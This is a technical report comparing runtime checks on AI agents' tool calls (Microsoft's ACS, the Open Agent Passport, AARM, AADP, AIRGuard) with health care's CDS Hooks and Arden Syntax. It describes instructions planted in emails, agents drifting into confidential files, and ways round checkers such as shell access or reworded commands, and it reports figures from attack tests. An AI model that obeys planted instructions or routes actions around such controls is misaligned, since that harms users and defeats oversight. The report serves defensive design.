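Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 so that a company could write a rule once and apply it in any agent framework. One of Microsoft's arguments for ACS is that ordinary access control checks only whether a credential may reach a resource, not what the agent has done so far. In Microsoft's example, a credential for the chat service Slack is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

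ACS defines eight points at which a policy can step in:

| Interception point | What the policy can inspect |
|---|---|
| agent_startup | Configuration, before the agent runs |
| input | The user's input, before the model receives it |
| pre_model_call | Everything about to go to the model |
| post_model_call | The model's response, before the runtime acts on it |
| pre_tool_call | The tool's name and arguments |
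| post_tool_call | The tool's output, before the model receives it |
| output | The final response, before it leaves the agent |
| agent_shutdown | The state of the session at its end |

Only pre_tool_call closely resembles the signing hook in CDS Hooks. The post_tool_call point exists largely because a tool's output can influence what an agent does next. For example, a policy at this point can remove instructions planted in an email before the model processes the email.

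At each point the host gives ACS a snapshot of the agent's situation, and ACS turns it into a standard input for the policy. For the office agent that is about to write to an outsider, the input would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "to": "pat@outside.example" }
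  },
  "snapshot": {
    "tool_call": {
      "id": "t1",
      "name": "send_email",
      "args": { "to": "pat@outside.example" }
    }
  },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "clearance": ["internal"],
    "security_labels": []
  }
}
```

The "policy_target" field holds the part being checked, here the arguments. The "snapshot" field holds the host's full account, which can also include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data and any approvals. The "annotations" field holds findings from other software, such as a service that detects leaks of confidential data. No such software has run in this example.

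A configuration file, the manifest, connects the pre_tool_call point to a policy and specifies where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and arguments. ACS first collects any annotations and then runs the policy, which Microsoft wrote in Rego, an existing language for such rules. The policy finds that the recipient is external and denies the call. ACS always converts the policy's result into one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The host then applies the verdict, in this case by not sending the email.

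ACS fails closed, so the host holds the email if the policy crashes or an annotation service breaks. Azure SRE Agent, also a Microsoft product, has the opposite default and lets the call through if a hook fails.

ACS also has no memory between calls, so the host has to supply the history each time. If the host tracked where a draft's text came from, it could include that in the snapshot. The financial firm whose assistant copied a fraudulent recommendation from a news feed could then have had a rule against such copying. But tracking the source of text is difficult, and ACS leaves it to the host.

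In CDS Hooks, an EHR calls a remote service. An ACS host instead loads ACS as a library and runs the policy through it, so the typical checker is a set of rules. An outside company could still supply the rules or a service that provides annotations. Microsoft demonstrates that a Python program and a Node program reach the same verdict from the same manifest. Because both load the same core code, this shows that rules can move between programs, but not that two companies could implement ACS separately and get the same verdicts. HL7's test for a mature hook is stricter, since it requires several independent implementations in production.

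The manifest in Microsoft's example is for version 0.3.1-beta. CrewAI, which makes one of the agent toolkits, publicly supports ACS. Microsoft also plans to use ACS as the policy language in the next version of its Agent Governance Toolkit. This open-source package was in public preview in April and had adapters or integrations for more than 20 frameworks.

Microsoft reports one test connected with the toolkit, in which it gave 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, to agents whose only safeguard was written safety instructions. The agents broke policy at a rate of 26.67%, which would be 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts. That is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, but it does not measure how well the toolkit works.

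### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke's proposal gives each agent a signed credential, called a passport, that lists what it may do and within what limits. Before a tool call runs, the checker verifies the passport's signature and checks that the passport lists the requested capability. It then finds the rules for that kind of action and compares the call's arguments with the limits. If a charge is in a currency the rules do not allow, for example, the checker denies it and returns a code for the reason. The checker signs a record of each decision, which an agent's owner could later use to show what the checker decided about a particular payment. The replies in CDS Hooks are unsigned, so they cannot be used this way.

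The passport also fails closed, so it denies a call if the policy is missing. Its design includes a third verdict, "escalate", for calls that need a person's approval, but the reference software did not yet support it in March 2026.

Version 1.0 evaluates each call separately, so an agent could make many small transfers that are each within the limit but together exceed what its owner intended. The sample passport caps daily charges, but it is unclear how rules that keep no running total would enforce that cap. A draft of version 1.1 adds totals over time.

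The details of Uchibeke's attack test make its headline figures of 74.6% and 0% less impressive. In the easiest tier, people made 788 attempts to get a banking agent to transfer money. The model refused 202, and the checker allowed 581 of the remaining 586 because its policy permitted almost anything. In the hardest tier, the policy had "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so the checker would deny every transfer, including legitimate ones. The 879 failed attempts would then show that the host obeyed the checker and that no attacker found a way around it, but not that the checker can tell a fraudulent payment from a legitimate one.

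Elsewhere, Uchibeke describes the hardest tier as permitting transfers to approved recipients within limits, which would be a better test but conflicts with the first description. Of the 2,419 denials across all tiers, 1,453 were for a capability the agent did not have, which fits the first description better.

The online service's median of 53 milliseconds excludes network travel time. Running the check on the agent's own machine took a median of 174 milliseconds, mostly because each check started a new Python process. At that rate, checking 200 tool calls would take about 35 seconds.

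Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the checker, lists adapters in production for five products, including Cursor and Claude Code.

### AARM

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes requirements for products and leaves the message format for later. A conforming product must be able to stop an action before it has any effect. It must also keep a record of what happened earlier in the session, compare each action with policy and the user's intent, attach identities to actions and sign a receipt for each one.

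The memory requirement deals with harm that can't be detected from any single call. In one example, an agent reads a table of customers and then emails a business partner. Its user is allowed to do each of these, but together the two calls send customers' personal data to an outside company. The Agent Governance Toolkit could not detect such sequences in April, though Microsoft planned to add this ability.

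Errico is also concerned about agents that drift without any attacker. A user asks for help preparing for a meeting with a client. The agent looks up the client, finds an email that mentions a competitor's prices, researches the competitor and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible justification. To detect this, Errico suggests comparing each action with the original request:

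d = 1 − cosine(embed(request), embed(action))

"Embed" turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two such lists point in nearly the same direction. A distance near 0 means the action closely matches the request. The customer sets the distance at which the system should intervene.

Errico requires products to take intent into account but only recommends this measure, so two products could conform while judging intent in unrelated ways. He gives no test results for the measure or any other part of the design. Judging intent is also harder than comparing an amount with a limit, and the legitimate actions a product blocks by mistake could easily outnumber the attacks.

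Under AARM, a checker can allow an action, deny it, modify its arguments, pause it for a person's approval ("step up") or hold it until more information is available ("defer"). Because AARM has no message format, a host and a checker that both conform to it would still need a custom connection. Errico, an independent researcher, hopes buyers will demand conformance from vendors before proprietary designs take over.

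### The Agent Action Decision Protocol

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) does specify the messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Individuals can post such drafts on their own, and this one is not an IETF standard.

The protocol has two steps, "decide" and "report". If an agent tries to pay a supplier €40, the host first sends a "decide" request with the type of action, the arguments and the cost. If the payment is within the rules, the checker reserves €40 of the daily budget, makes a permanent record and returns a permit. The reservation prevents two simultaneous requests from both spending the last €40. The host must then send exactly one report of the outcome, which can be success, failure, timeout or no attempt. If the permit has a deadline and no report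 arrives in time, the checker cancels the permit and releases the money.

This makes feedback part of the protocol. In CDS Hooks, an EHR can skip feedback, which records only what the clinician did with a card. Saha's report records what happened to the action itself.

The checker returns one of six verdicts. "Permit" and "deny" have their usual meanings, and "propose" means that a person must approve first. "Observe" is for reads that change nothing, "dry_run" for rehearsals, and "replay" for a request that the checker has already decided. In Saha's example, the checker returns "propose" for a transfer of €4,000. A person approves, and the host sends a new request with the number of the approval, which can be used only once. The checker then evaluates the transfer again, because somebody may have used up the budget or stopped all agents in the meantime.

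One rule forbids agents from taking an irreversible action without a person's approval. An action counts as reversible if the host has a registered way to undo it. Saha concedes that the undo may still fail, since a refund request may arrive after the recipient has moved the money.

The request also includes the model's reason for the action, but the checker is only allowed to record it. This is sensible because an attacker who controls the model can also influence that reason. AARM would rely more on context, though it too treats the model's output as untrustworthy and starts from what the user originally asked for.

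The reference software, onedoor, takes about half a millisecond for a decision and a report on one machine, without a network. Developers have written five connections to hosts, two of them experimental. One of the experimental connections breaks the protocol by sending its report when it receives the permit, before the action has happened. Saha reports no tests against attackers and lists several requirements that onedoor does not meet yet.

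AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, serves a similar purpose for software in general. It standardises requests to check whether a given subject may perform a given action on a given resource, and the basic response is yes or no. An agent's host could use it for simple permissions, but would need something more to handle budgets and expiring approvals.

### How the agent interfaces compare with CDS Hooks

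| | CDS Hooks | Claude Code hooks | ACS | AADP draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clinician selects or signs an order, among others | PreToolUse, before a tool call | Eight points in the agent's run | Host is about to perform a governed action |
| Context | User, patient, draft orders, requested records | Tool name, arguments, session details | Arguments, host's snapshot, annotations, tool labels | Action type, arguments, cost, stated reason |
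| Answer | Cards to read, no verdict | Allow, deny, ask or rewrite | Allow, warn, deny or escalate | Six verdicts, each with a reason code |
| Feedback | Optional report on each card | Separate event after the tool runs | Later snapshots, if the host includes it | One mandatory report per permit |
| Identity | EHR signs a token | Web service can require a secret token | Host supplies the user and roles | Both sides must prove who they are |
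| Failure | EHR decides | Call proceeds by default | Action held | Customer must choose; holding is recommended |

The agent interfaces all have verdicts, which CDS Hooks lacks, but they specify context less fully. An EHR and a checker share FHIR, so both use the same field for the dose. ACS standardises the outer structure of its input, but one email tool may call the recipient "to" and another "recipients", and a rule written for the first would miss the second. Agreeing on names for actions and their arguments is a separate task.

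CDS Hooks also separates the host and checker more clearly. In ACS, the two normally run in the same program, so there is no connection to secure, but the host's owner also controls the checker. AADP separates them and requires both to prove their identity. Anyone who holds an AADP permit can still use it, but Saha plans a signed version tied to one exact action.

### Actions that never reach the checker

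A check covers only the actions that the host routes through it. An agent barred from using "send_email" might still be able to reach a mail server with a general tool, such as a shell, and a rule attached to "send_email" would not apply. Saha requires that no unsupervised path to a governed action exist, but the protocol cannot detect such a path, so the customer has to look for it. There are fewer ways around the check on a hospital order, because the clinician normally has to sign the order in the EHR before the pharmacy receives it.

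Gaps occur within single products too. In Claude Code, PreToolUse fires when the model calls a skill (a set of stored instructions), but not when the user types the skill's name. Anthropic provides another event for that case. In Azure SRE Agent, a hook on the main agent covers the launch of a helper agent but not the helper's tool calls, unless the customer installs the hook more widely. A PreToolUse hook in Azure SRE Agent also never fires if it does not specify which tools it applies to.

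Even when a call reaches the checker, the rule may be too narrow. Microsoft warns that its sample script, which blocks "rm -rf", would miss the same command written as "rm -r -f". The company recommends blocklists for catching honest mistakes and relies on access policies for restrictions that must be enforced.

Errico compares several places to put the checker, each of which leaves different gaps. A network gateway covers every call that uses MCP, and the agent's own code cannot easily avoid it, but it misses direct web requests and shell commands. A check inside the runtime has the most context, including the user's original request, but a programming mistake can let calls bypass it. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to avoid, but it covers only low-level events such as "open a connection" and cannot distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger. Errico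 recommends combining them.

Customers of a hosted agent such as ChatGPT have fewer choices, because the vendor controls the network, the code and the machines. They need the vendor to provide a hook for checking actions, and they have to trust it to run before every action. Errico wants such hooks to finish before the action starts and to offer a setting that blocks the action if the hook fails. Without a hook, a company can check the agent's calls to the company's own systems as they arrive, but it cannot control what the agent does elsewhere.

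## What must host and checker agree on before a check can be shared?

The host and checker must agree on what the data mean, such as which code stands for a potassium test, which unit the result is in, and which tool calls count as payments. They can share a message format and still disagree on these points. Health care had a standard language for writing clinical checks, Arden Syntax, more than twenty years before CDS Hooks. Hospitals could read one another's rules but rarely used them.

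### The curly braces problem

By the mid-1980s several hospitals had computer rules that improved care, each written for its own system. According to *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993), moving a rule to another hospital took nearly as much work as creating it. In June 1989 researchers from the United States and Europe met at Columbia University's Arden Homestead to decide what they could share. They chose rules that work independently, such as a warning that a patient's kidneys are too weak for a certain antibiotic. They also decided to standardise only the language for writing rules and let each vendor run them in its own way, hoping that more groups would take part.

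The example below is a shortened Arden rule for digoxin, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms when the patient's potassium is low. It adapts a database query from Pryor and Hripcsak.

```
data:
  potassium := read last ({select potas from electro}
               where it occurred within the past 2 days);
  on_digoxin := read exist ({select drug from orders
               where drug = 'DIGOX'});
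logic:
  if on_digoxin and potassium < 3.5 then conclude true; endif;
action:
  write "Low potassium: digoxin may cause an arrhythmia.";
```

Everything outside the curly braces is standard Arden. The braces contain queries in the local hospital's database language. The first reads the column "potas" in the table "electro". At a hospital with a different kind of database, somebody might have to replace the first query with "{123 from 456 to 460}" and rewrite the drug query. The word "last" and the two-day limit can stay, because each hospital's software adds them to the local query.

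The designers knew about this gap. They had reviewed several well-known hospital systems and found that vocabularies and databases varied so much that they did not attempt a common query language. Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax*, trace the name "curly braces problem" to this decision and point out that any format for sharing medical rules faces the same difficulty.

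Host and checker must agree on the unit of a value as well as the column that holds it. *Mapping the Entire Record* (Kraus, Toddenroth and colleagues, 2020) shows glucose readings from a German hospital, the first of which is 130 mg/dL. A hospital that uses mmol/L would store the same reading as 7.2. If it borrowed a rule written for mg/dL that warns when glucose falls below 70, the rule would fire for almost every patient.

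A rule also can't replace a doctor's common sense. In Pryor and Hripcsak's example, a doctor would recognise a potassium result of 56.6 as a laboratory error. She would also disregard a result from four years ago. Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate all such cases, including ones that arise only in another hospital's data.

By 1993, seventeen universities and vendors were working with Arden, and Columbia had set up a library of rules contributed by five institutions. Siemens, McKesson and Allscripts later built the language into their products. But Kawamoto, Del Fiol and colleagues (*Standards for Scalable Clinical Decision Support*, 2010) reported little sharing between hospitals, except among customers of the same vendor, whose systems needed less rework. They based this on experience rather than a count. Still, some of them had led the HL7 groups responsible for these standards, so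 they had little reason to understate the standards' success.

Sharing could fail even inside one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes 2,300 medication rules that worked only in an outpatient record system. Other parts of the organisation could probably have used them, but only by copying them manually.

Kraus and colleagues developed a solution that worked well locally at the university hospital in Erlangen. EHR vendors rarely let outside software query their databases, and for years the hospital had to export text reports at intervals and extract the numbers from them. After the vendor provided a better connection in 2017, the hospital's developers built a partial copy of each patient's record, with 22 series of measurements, for all the rules to use. Fetching a fresh copy took 1.6 seconds on average, and using a stored copy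 up to two minutes old took 68 milliseconds. The system had run in routine care for more than two years when they described it. But the copy is organised like the tabs on that hospital's screens, so a rule written for it would need new paths to the data at another hospital.

### Sending the data to the rule

Another approach is to keep the rule in one place and send it the patient's data. HL7 and the Object Management Group, a software standards body, developed the Decision Support Service standard for this purpose. The record system sends structured data to a service, which returns conclusions about the patient. Hospitals do not run the rule themselves, so they do not need to agree on a language for writing it.

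Jenders and colleagues see this as a way around the curly braces problem, but it works only if the service can interpret the data it receives. Kawamoto and colleagues noted in 2010 that HL7 was still standardising the messages' contents. A hospital could therefore call the digoxin service correctly but send the potassium result under a local code that the service did not recognise.

HL7 designed the virtual medical record to fill this gap. HL7's existing models were too elaborate for decision support. The laboratory results model had more than fifty component classes and covered details that rules seldom need, such as who performed the test. The virtual medical record was a simpler description of the patient's data and the service's conclusions. The original proposal also covered actions the service could have the record system take, such as placing an order or showing an alert, but HL7 left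 that part out of its project.

The new model still let users choose their own codes, so two services could both follow it and use different codes for asthma. *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients* describes a system for chronic lung disease whose developers added standard vocabularies themselves so that other systems could understand its messages.

A data model designed for checkers is of little use if record systems cannot supply data in that form. The virtual medical record, one such model, could represent most of the data that typical Arden rules need, but only a few production systems had adopted it when Jenders and colleagues wrote. Kawamoto and colleagues blame the low use of such standards on their complexity, a lack of tools and a shortage of ready-made rules. HL7's decision support group later moved to FHIR because, according to HL7,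 EHR vendors strongly supported it.

Infobutton, another HL7 standard from this period, did better. It lets a clinician click a button beside, say, a drug name. The record system then sends a reference publisher the drug's name, some facts about the patient and the clinician's current task, and the publisher returns relevant reading. This met a clear need. *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* cites studies in which clinicians had about one question for every two patients and more than 60% of the questions went unanswered. Kawamoto and colleagues reported rapid adoption by publishers and EHR vendors, and *Genomic Information for Clinicians in the Electronic Health Record* notes that US certification came to require infobuttons.

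Infobutton probably also spread because it tolerates mistakes. If the publisher returns a page about the wrong form of a drug, the clinician can close it. But if a checker fails to recognise the drug, it may give no warning, and the clinician has no way to notice.

### What FHIR and shared codes settled

The team behind SMART apps, at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, started CDS Hooks in 2015. HL7's decision support group now manages it, according to Trisotech's *What is CDS-Hooks?*. Unlike the Decision Support Service, CDS Hooks uses FHIR for the data, along with existing codes such as RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests.

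With these in place, the query for potassium can be the same at every hospital. Written as a prefetch template, it looks like this:

```
Observation?patient={{context.patientId}}&code=http://loinc.org|2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The code 2823-3 means potassium in serum or plasma. This query has curly braces too, but they contain a standard placeholder that every EHR fills in the same way.

Hospitals still have to match their own tests to LOINC codes, and they may choose different codes. The warfarin service described earlier requests the patient's INR under 6301-6, the code for a plasma test. A clinic that measures INR from a finger prick may use 34714-6, the code for whole blood. The query would then return nothing, just as it would if nobody had measured the patient's INR. The developer can request both codes, but has to know that both are in use.

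Diagnoses also vary in detail. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of a rule about diabetes. SNOMED CT, a detailed medical vocabulary, has separate codes for type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled diabetes, and the rule has to recognise these and all the other variants. A rule that depends on such fine distinctions may not work at all in a hospital that uses a coarser system, such as the older ICD-9 billing codes.

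HL7's group considered FHIR insufficient by itself, so it planned to add more detailed clinical definitions on top of it. The group wanted to include these in US Core, the basic set of FHIR definitions for American systems.

Sharing remained difficult after 2015. The National Academy of Medicine's *Optimizing Strategies for Clinical Decision Support* (2017) reported that it was hard even between organisations with the same EHR system. Medexter, which sells Arden software, reports in *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* that Arden rules still needed local changes at each new site, and that HL7 was working on using FHIR to reduce these changes. In 2023 *Playing in the clinical decision support sandbox* observed that health systems often still built their own rules with their vendors' tools. None of these is a survey, and some hospitals may prefer their own rules. Still, shared data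 and codes seem to have made sharing possible but not routine.

### Naming what an agent is about to do

Agents have no equivalent of RxNorm for their tools. Suppose a company wants to stop agents from paying anyone more than $500, and it uses two payment tools. These are made-up calls for the same $600 payment:

```json
[
  { "name": "create_payout",
    "args": { "amount": 60000, "currency": "usd", "recipient": "acct_19" } },
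  { "name": "send_money",
    "args": { "to": "Acme Ltd", "value": 600 } }
]
```

The first tool counts in cents and the second in dollars. A rule that sets a $500 limit for the first tool would use the number 50,000. The same number in a rule for the second tool would allow a payment of $40,000. An agent could also pay by filling in a form on a bank's website, where the tool call might be only a click at a certain position on the screen.

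Microsoft's Agent Control Specification passes raw arguments to the policy, so whoever writes a rule has to know the names and units each tool uses. The partial copy of the record at Erlangen had the same weakness, because it gave rules plenty of data but arranged in a way specific to that site.

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, translate each tool call into a common form before checking it. They call the result a normalized action and write it as:

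ā = (κ, y, e, s)

| Part | Meaning | For the $600 payment |
|---|---|---|
| κ, capability | Type of operation, from a fixed list | Make a payment |
| y, target | What the action affects | Acme's account |
| e, effect | Visible change if the action runs | $600 leaves the company's account |
| s, influencing resource | Content that most directly led to the action | Invoice in an email |

AIRGuard then compares the action with the agent's current authority, a record of who gave permission, to which agent, for which capabilities and targets, and for how long. Permission can come from the user or a trusted policy, but never from a web page or a tool's output. If the user asked only for an inbox summary, the agent has no authority to pay the invoice, even if the amount and recipient are correct. A single step can narrow the authority given for the whole task but cannot widen it.

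For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one cannot permit an action outside the agent's authority. AIRGuard can allow an action, log it, ask the user, inspect it further, isolate it in one of two ways, or block it. It also keeps a history so it can catch an agent that reads a secret and then contacts an outside server.

The influencing resource could have exposed the news item behind the financial firm's fraudulent recommendation, but only if the host had identified it correctly. An agent may read an email, a contract and several web pages before deciding to pay. If the email prompted the payment but the host names the contract, the checker will trust the action too much.

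Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard with four models, which newer ones have since overtaken. One set of 150 tasks covered code, files, finance, law and telecoms. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 7% to 27% of the malicious tasks, depending on the model. With AIRGuard, they succeeded in 1% to 6%. For one model, the researchers also put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it. Attacks then succeeded in 17% of the malicious tasks, compared with 22% without a defence and 4% with the full system.

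The agents completed 72% to 78% of the harmless tasks with AIRGuard, down from 86% to 94% without a defence. On a second benchmark, about malicious add-ons and helper files, AIRGuard reduced harmless work by at most four percentage points. The larger loss on the first set may be partly because a general list of capabilities is too crude for specialised work. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two other defences, which work on different principles, lost even more on those tasks.

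Two cases show how crude the control can be. In one attack, a helper script was supposed to add a slide to a presentation but would also have inserted a hidden note. The agent had authority to read, write and respond, but not to run programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script, which stopped the attack but also left the user without the slide. In the other case, AIRGuard refused access to the first of eight purchasing files and allowed the other seven. The agent never produced the misleading ranking of suppliers that the attacker wanted, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the refused file. This counts as a success, although AIRGuard had apparently not identified what was wrong with the ranking.

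A correctly translated action may still be illegitimate. Seventeen attacks in the second benchmark got past AIRGuard when the agents used OpenAI's models. In eleven of them, AIRGuard did not recognise the decisive action as part of an attack.

### One vocabulary or several

AIRGuard used the same list of capabilities in all five fields, which suggests that a general vocabulary is feasible for broad categories such as reading, writing and running programs. Those categories are enough for a rule that an agent may not run a program it has just downloaded. A spending limit also requires the amount, the currency, the recipient and whether the amount includes fees. AIRGuard's effect field has room for these details, but Qin and colleagues define it only as a short structured description, so two developers could fill it in differently.

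For a code deployment, a checker would instead want to know which version of the code the agent is about to release, where it will run and whether the company can reverse the release. Companies often have their own names for these things. One calls its live system "prod" and another "live-eu", much as one hospital called potassium "potas".

In health IT, FHIR defines the structure of an order, while separate organisations maintain the codes for drugs and laboratory tests. Agent interfaces will probably develop a similar split, with a short general list of actions and more detailed terms for each sector. The terms for payments could come early, because banks already share currency codes and an international message standard, ISO 20022, with fields for the amount and the recipient. There seem to be fewer existing standards to borrow from for code deployment.

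Somebody also has to connect each tool to the vocabulary. Qin and colleagues say that AIRGuard needs an adapter for each agent framework, and that some frameworks would need deeper changes because they hide an action's effects inside the tool's server. Agents have an advantage here over hospitals, which each had their own database. Thousands of companies may use the same email or payment tool, so its maker could publish one translation for all of them.

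As with the Model Context Protocol's tool labels, people could trust a published translation only as much as they trust whoever made it. Language models could cheaply draft translations for the remaining tools, but an unnoticed mix-up of cents and dollars in one draft would make every customer's spending limit for that tool wrong by a factor of 100.

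## How can the interface change without breaking the checkers that depend on it?

CDS Hooks relies mainly on the rule that nobody may change a published hook in a way that breaks existing checkers. Anyone who wants to make such a change has to publish it as a new hook with a new name. HL7 replaced two early hooks this way. Eight years after an EHR developer proposed the change, HL7 still had no agreed process for retiring the old ones.

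### Separate versions for the core and the hooks

The core specification, which defines the messages, has its own version number, and so does each hook. AlexTatiyants (2018), in *docs / Issue #154 Hook Versioning*, suggested this before CDS Hooks 1.0 came out, so that a developer could combine, say, version 1.0 of the core with version 1.2 of a hook. HL7 can therefore add a hook for a new point in the workflow without changing the messages that EHRs already support. HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* describes a plan for changes to the core to become rare while new hooks continue to appear.

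HL7 sorts changes to a hook by their effect on existing software:

| Change to a hook | Effect on its version |
|---|---|
| Correct or clarify the documentation | Patch, such as 1.0 to 1.0.1 |
| Add an optional field to the context | Minor, such as 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Add a required field | Major, so a new name |
| Remove a field, or change its type, its meaning or whether it is required | Major, so a new name |
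| Change whether prefetch templates can use a field | Major, so a new name |
| Change what the hook means | Major, so a new name |

Adding a required field is a major change because EHRs that already support the hook do not send it. Adding an optional field is safe as long as unrecognised fields do not break the checkers. HL7's *Supported Hooks*, part of the insurers' guide, requires the insurer's checker to ignore unknown parts of the context.

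The accompanying text is slightly looser than the table because it lets authors relax restrictions. Making a required field optional relaxes a restriction on the EHR, but it can break a checker. If the patient's identifier became optional, the warfarin service might be unable to look up the patient's medications. The table correctly classifies making a required field optional as a major change.

The standard fields of a request include no version number, so a checker relies on the hook's name to identify the major version. A later major version of "order-sign", for example, might be called "order-sign-2". The checker can only guess the minor version from the fields that are present.

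HL7 does not always apply the rules strictly. The change log for its order-sign hook lists a version 1.1.0, which extended the hook to orders that a clinician revises and signs again. These orders usually no longer have the status "draft". A checker written for version 1.0 might compare a revised warfarin order with the patient's active prescriptions, find the same prescription and warn about a duplicate. That looks like a change in meaning, but HL7 numbered it as a minor change. The top of the hook's page still lists version 1.0.

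### Maturity levels

A new name is expensive once many products use the old one, so it helps to find mistakes early. HL7 rates each hook from 0 to 6, and each level adds to the requirements of the one before:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 0, Draft | The definition follows HL7's format |
| 1, Submitted | The author has asked the community for comments |
| 2, Tested | One EHR and two independent services have exchanged semi-realistic data |
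| 3, Considered | Three or more organisations have made ten comments, and developers have tested the hook at two testing events |
| 4, Documented | Several prototypes exist, and the definition explains when not to use the hook |
| 5, Mature | Two EHRs and three independent services use it in production, and it has passed a vote as a trial-use standard |
| 6, Normative | It has passed a further vote to lock it down |

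A hook can therefore have an excellent definition and still not rise above level 4. HL7's *Ballots* lists the ratings proposed in September 2023 as 5 for order-sign and 4 for order-select. HL7 has since put to a vote whether to make order-sign and patient-view normative. The patient-view hook fires when a clinician opens a patient's record.

### How two hooks got new names

In 2018, CDS Hooks had one hook for prescribing medications (medication-prescribe) and another for reviewing any set of orders before signing (order-review). Josh Mandel, who had worked on the design in 2015, called this division "my rough guess about how to break up the world".

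Varghese (2018), in *Ordering related hooks (deprecate medication-prescribe)*, argued that the medication-prescribe hook did not match how EHRs work. He was in charge of CDS Hooks at Epic, a large EHR vendor. Epic's users put medications and procedures into one "cart" and sign them together, so a hook for medications alone duplicated part of order-review, and he was reluctant to build it.

He also disliked the name "order-review", because to clinicians it suggests looking over orders that somebody has already signed. The confusion mattered in practice. Another participant, Alex Tatiyants, knew of a system that triggered the hook continuously throughout the ordering process. A checker designed to run once, on finished orders, would have run there repeatedly on unfinished ones.

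Another participant, Lloyd McKenzie, wanted a separate hook for when the clinician picks a drug, and Varghese agreed that some advice should not wait until the order is complete. The new hooks, order-select and order-sign, cover selection and signing for all kinds of orders.

The replacement also renamed the data. The orders are in a field called "medications" in medication-prescribe, "orders" in order-review and "draftOrders" in order-sign. During such a transition, a checker's developer can support old and new EHRs by listing the service twice:

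```json
{
  "services": [
    { "hook": "order-review", "id": "warfarin-check-old",
      "description": "Interaction check for older EHRs" },
    { "hook": "order-sign", "id": "warfarin-check",
      "description": "Interaction check at signature" }
  ]
}
```

An EHR calls the entry for the hook it supports. Both entries can use the same medical rule, and only the code that reads the orders has to differ.

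HL7 could replace the medication-prescribe and order-review hooks with little disruption because hardly anyone depended on them. Kevin Shekleton, who worked on another EHR, knew of only a couple of people experimenting with medication-prescribe and nobody who had implemented order-review.

Retiring hooks took much longer. When Varghese asked how to retire one, his colleague Isaac Vetter replied, "We really haven't tackled deprecation." Varghese raised the question again that November in *What is the process for deprecating a hook?* (mattvarghese, 2018). Vetter then proposed a procedure with stricter rules for more mature hooks. At maturity levels 0 and 1, a hook could be withdrawn by its author alone. At levels 2 and 3, an EHR and an independent service that had tested the hook would have to agree, and at level 5 HL7 would hold a vote. Varghese asked what number a deprecated hook should have,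 perhaps −1 or 99. The issue was still open in January 2025.

Meanwhile, the old names remained in other documents. HL7's guide to insurers' documentation requirements still used order-review in 2019, when HL7 accepted a comment that it should stop. The fifth release of FHIR still mentioned medication-prescribe, and a request that HL7 correct this was still unresolved in April 2024. The current hook library still includes HL7's *order-review*, with a notice described as "a placeholder" until CDS Hooks has a settled process. The same notice appears in HL7's *IP Review*, a check of the library's draft from November 2026. It is unclear whether any EHR still calls either hook.

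The old hooks' maturity ratings are also doubtful. The library rates order-review at level 3 and HL7's *Medication Prescribe* at level 2. But Vetter (2018), in *how mature are our hooks?*, said that order-review was mostly untested and that medication-prescribe was the one that had been tested, and Mandel agreed. Developers may have tested order-review later, though this seems unlikely because the hook was about to be replaced. HL7 now asks implementers whether its ratings are accurate.

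### FHIR versions and private extensions

A hook can stay the same while the orders inside it change format, because CDS Hooks works with several versions of FHIR. A prescription is a "MedicationOrder" in DSTU2 and a "MedicationRequest" in the later STU3 and R4. A request for a procedure is a "ProcedureRequest" in DSTU2 and STU3 and a "ServiceRequest" in R4. All the FHIR data in one context must use the same version, but the request sent to the checker has no standard field for stating which. The checker's developer has to find out the version from the hospital or the EHR's FHIR server.

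Smaller differences are easier to miss. R4 puts the amount of a dose inside an element called "doseAndRate", which STU3 does not have. HL7's examples for order-sign mistakenly swap the two, using "doseAndRate" in the STU3 example and the old layout in the R4 one. A developer who copied the R4 example could build a checker that finds no dose in a real R4 order, so a rule about maximum doses would never fire.

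EHR vendors can also add their own data in a field called "extension", a name HL7 promises never to use for anything else. One of HL7's examples adds the clinician's specialty, "gastroenterology", under the name "com.cds-hooks.sandbox.myextension-practitionerspecialty". The long name prevents two vendors from accidentally using the same name for different things, but HL7 only recommends such names and has asked whether to require them.

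Even with unique names, vendors can send the same information in different ways. If three vendors each send the specialty under their own name, a checker needs separate code for each, and a checker that supports only one vendor's name works fully only in that vendor's EHR. HL7's answer is to turn anything useful enough to standardise into an ordinary field. The insurers' guide tried out settings for its checkers as an extension in 2018, and McKenzie said the plan was to propose them for the core if they proved useful. This works only if somebody follows through, and a vendor whose customers already depend on its private field has little reason to.

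### When regulation fixes a version

The federal certification programme for health software ties some requirements to exact versions of standards. *HTI-4*, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), took effect on 1 October 2025. The rule's criteria use CDS Hooks 2.0.1 and version 2.0.1 of the insurers' guide, CRD, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-4 Overview and Key Dates for Certification Program*. That version of CRD was almost 21 months old when the rule took effect, and HL7 has since published 2.2.1.

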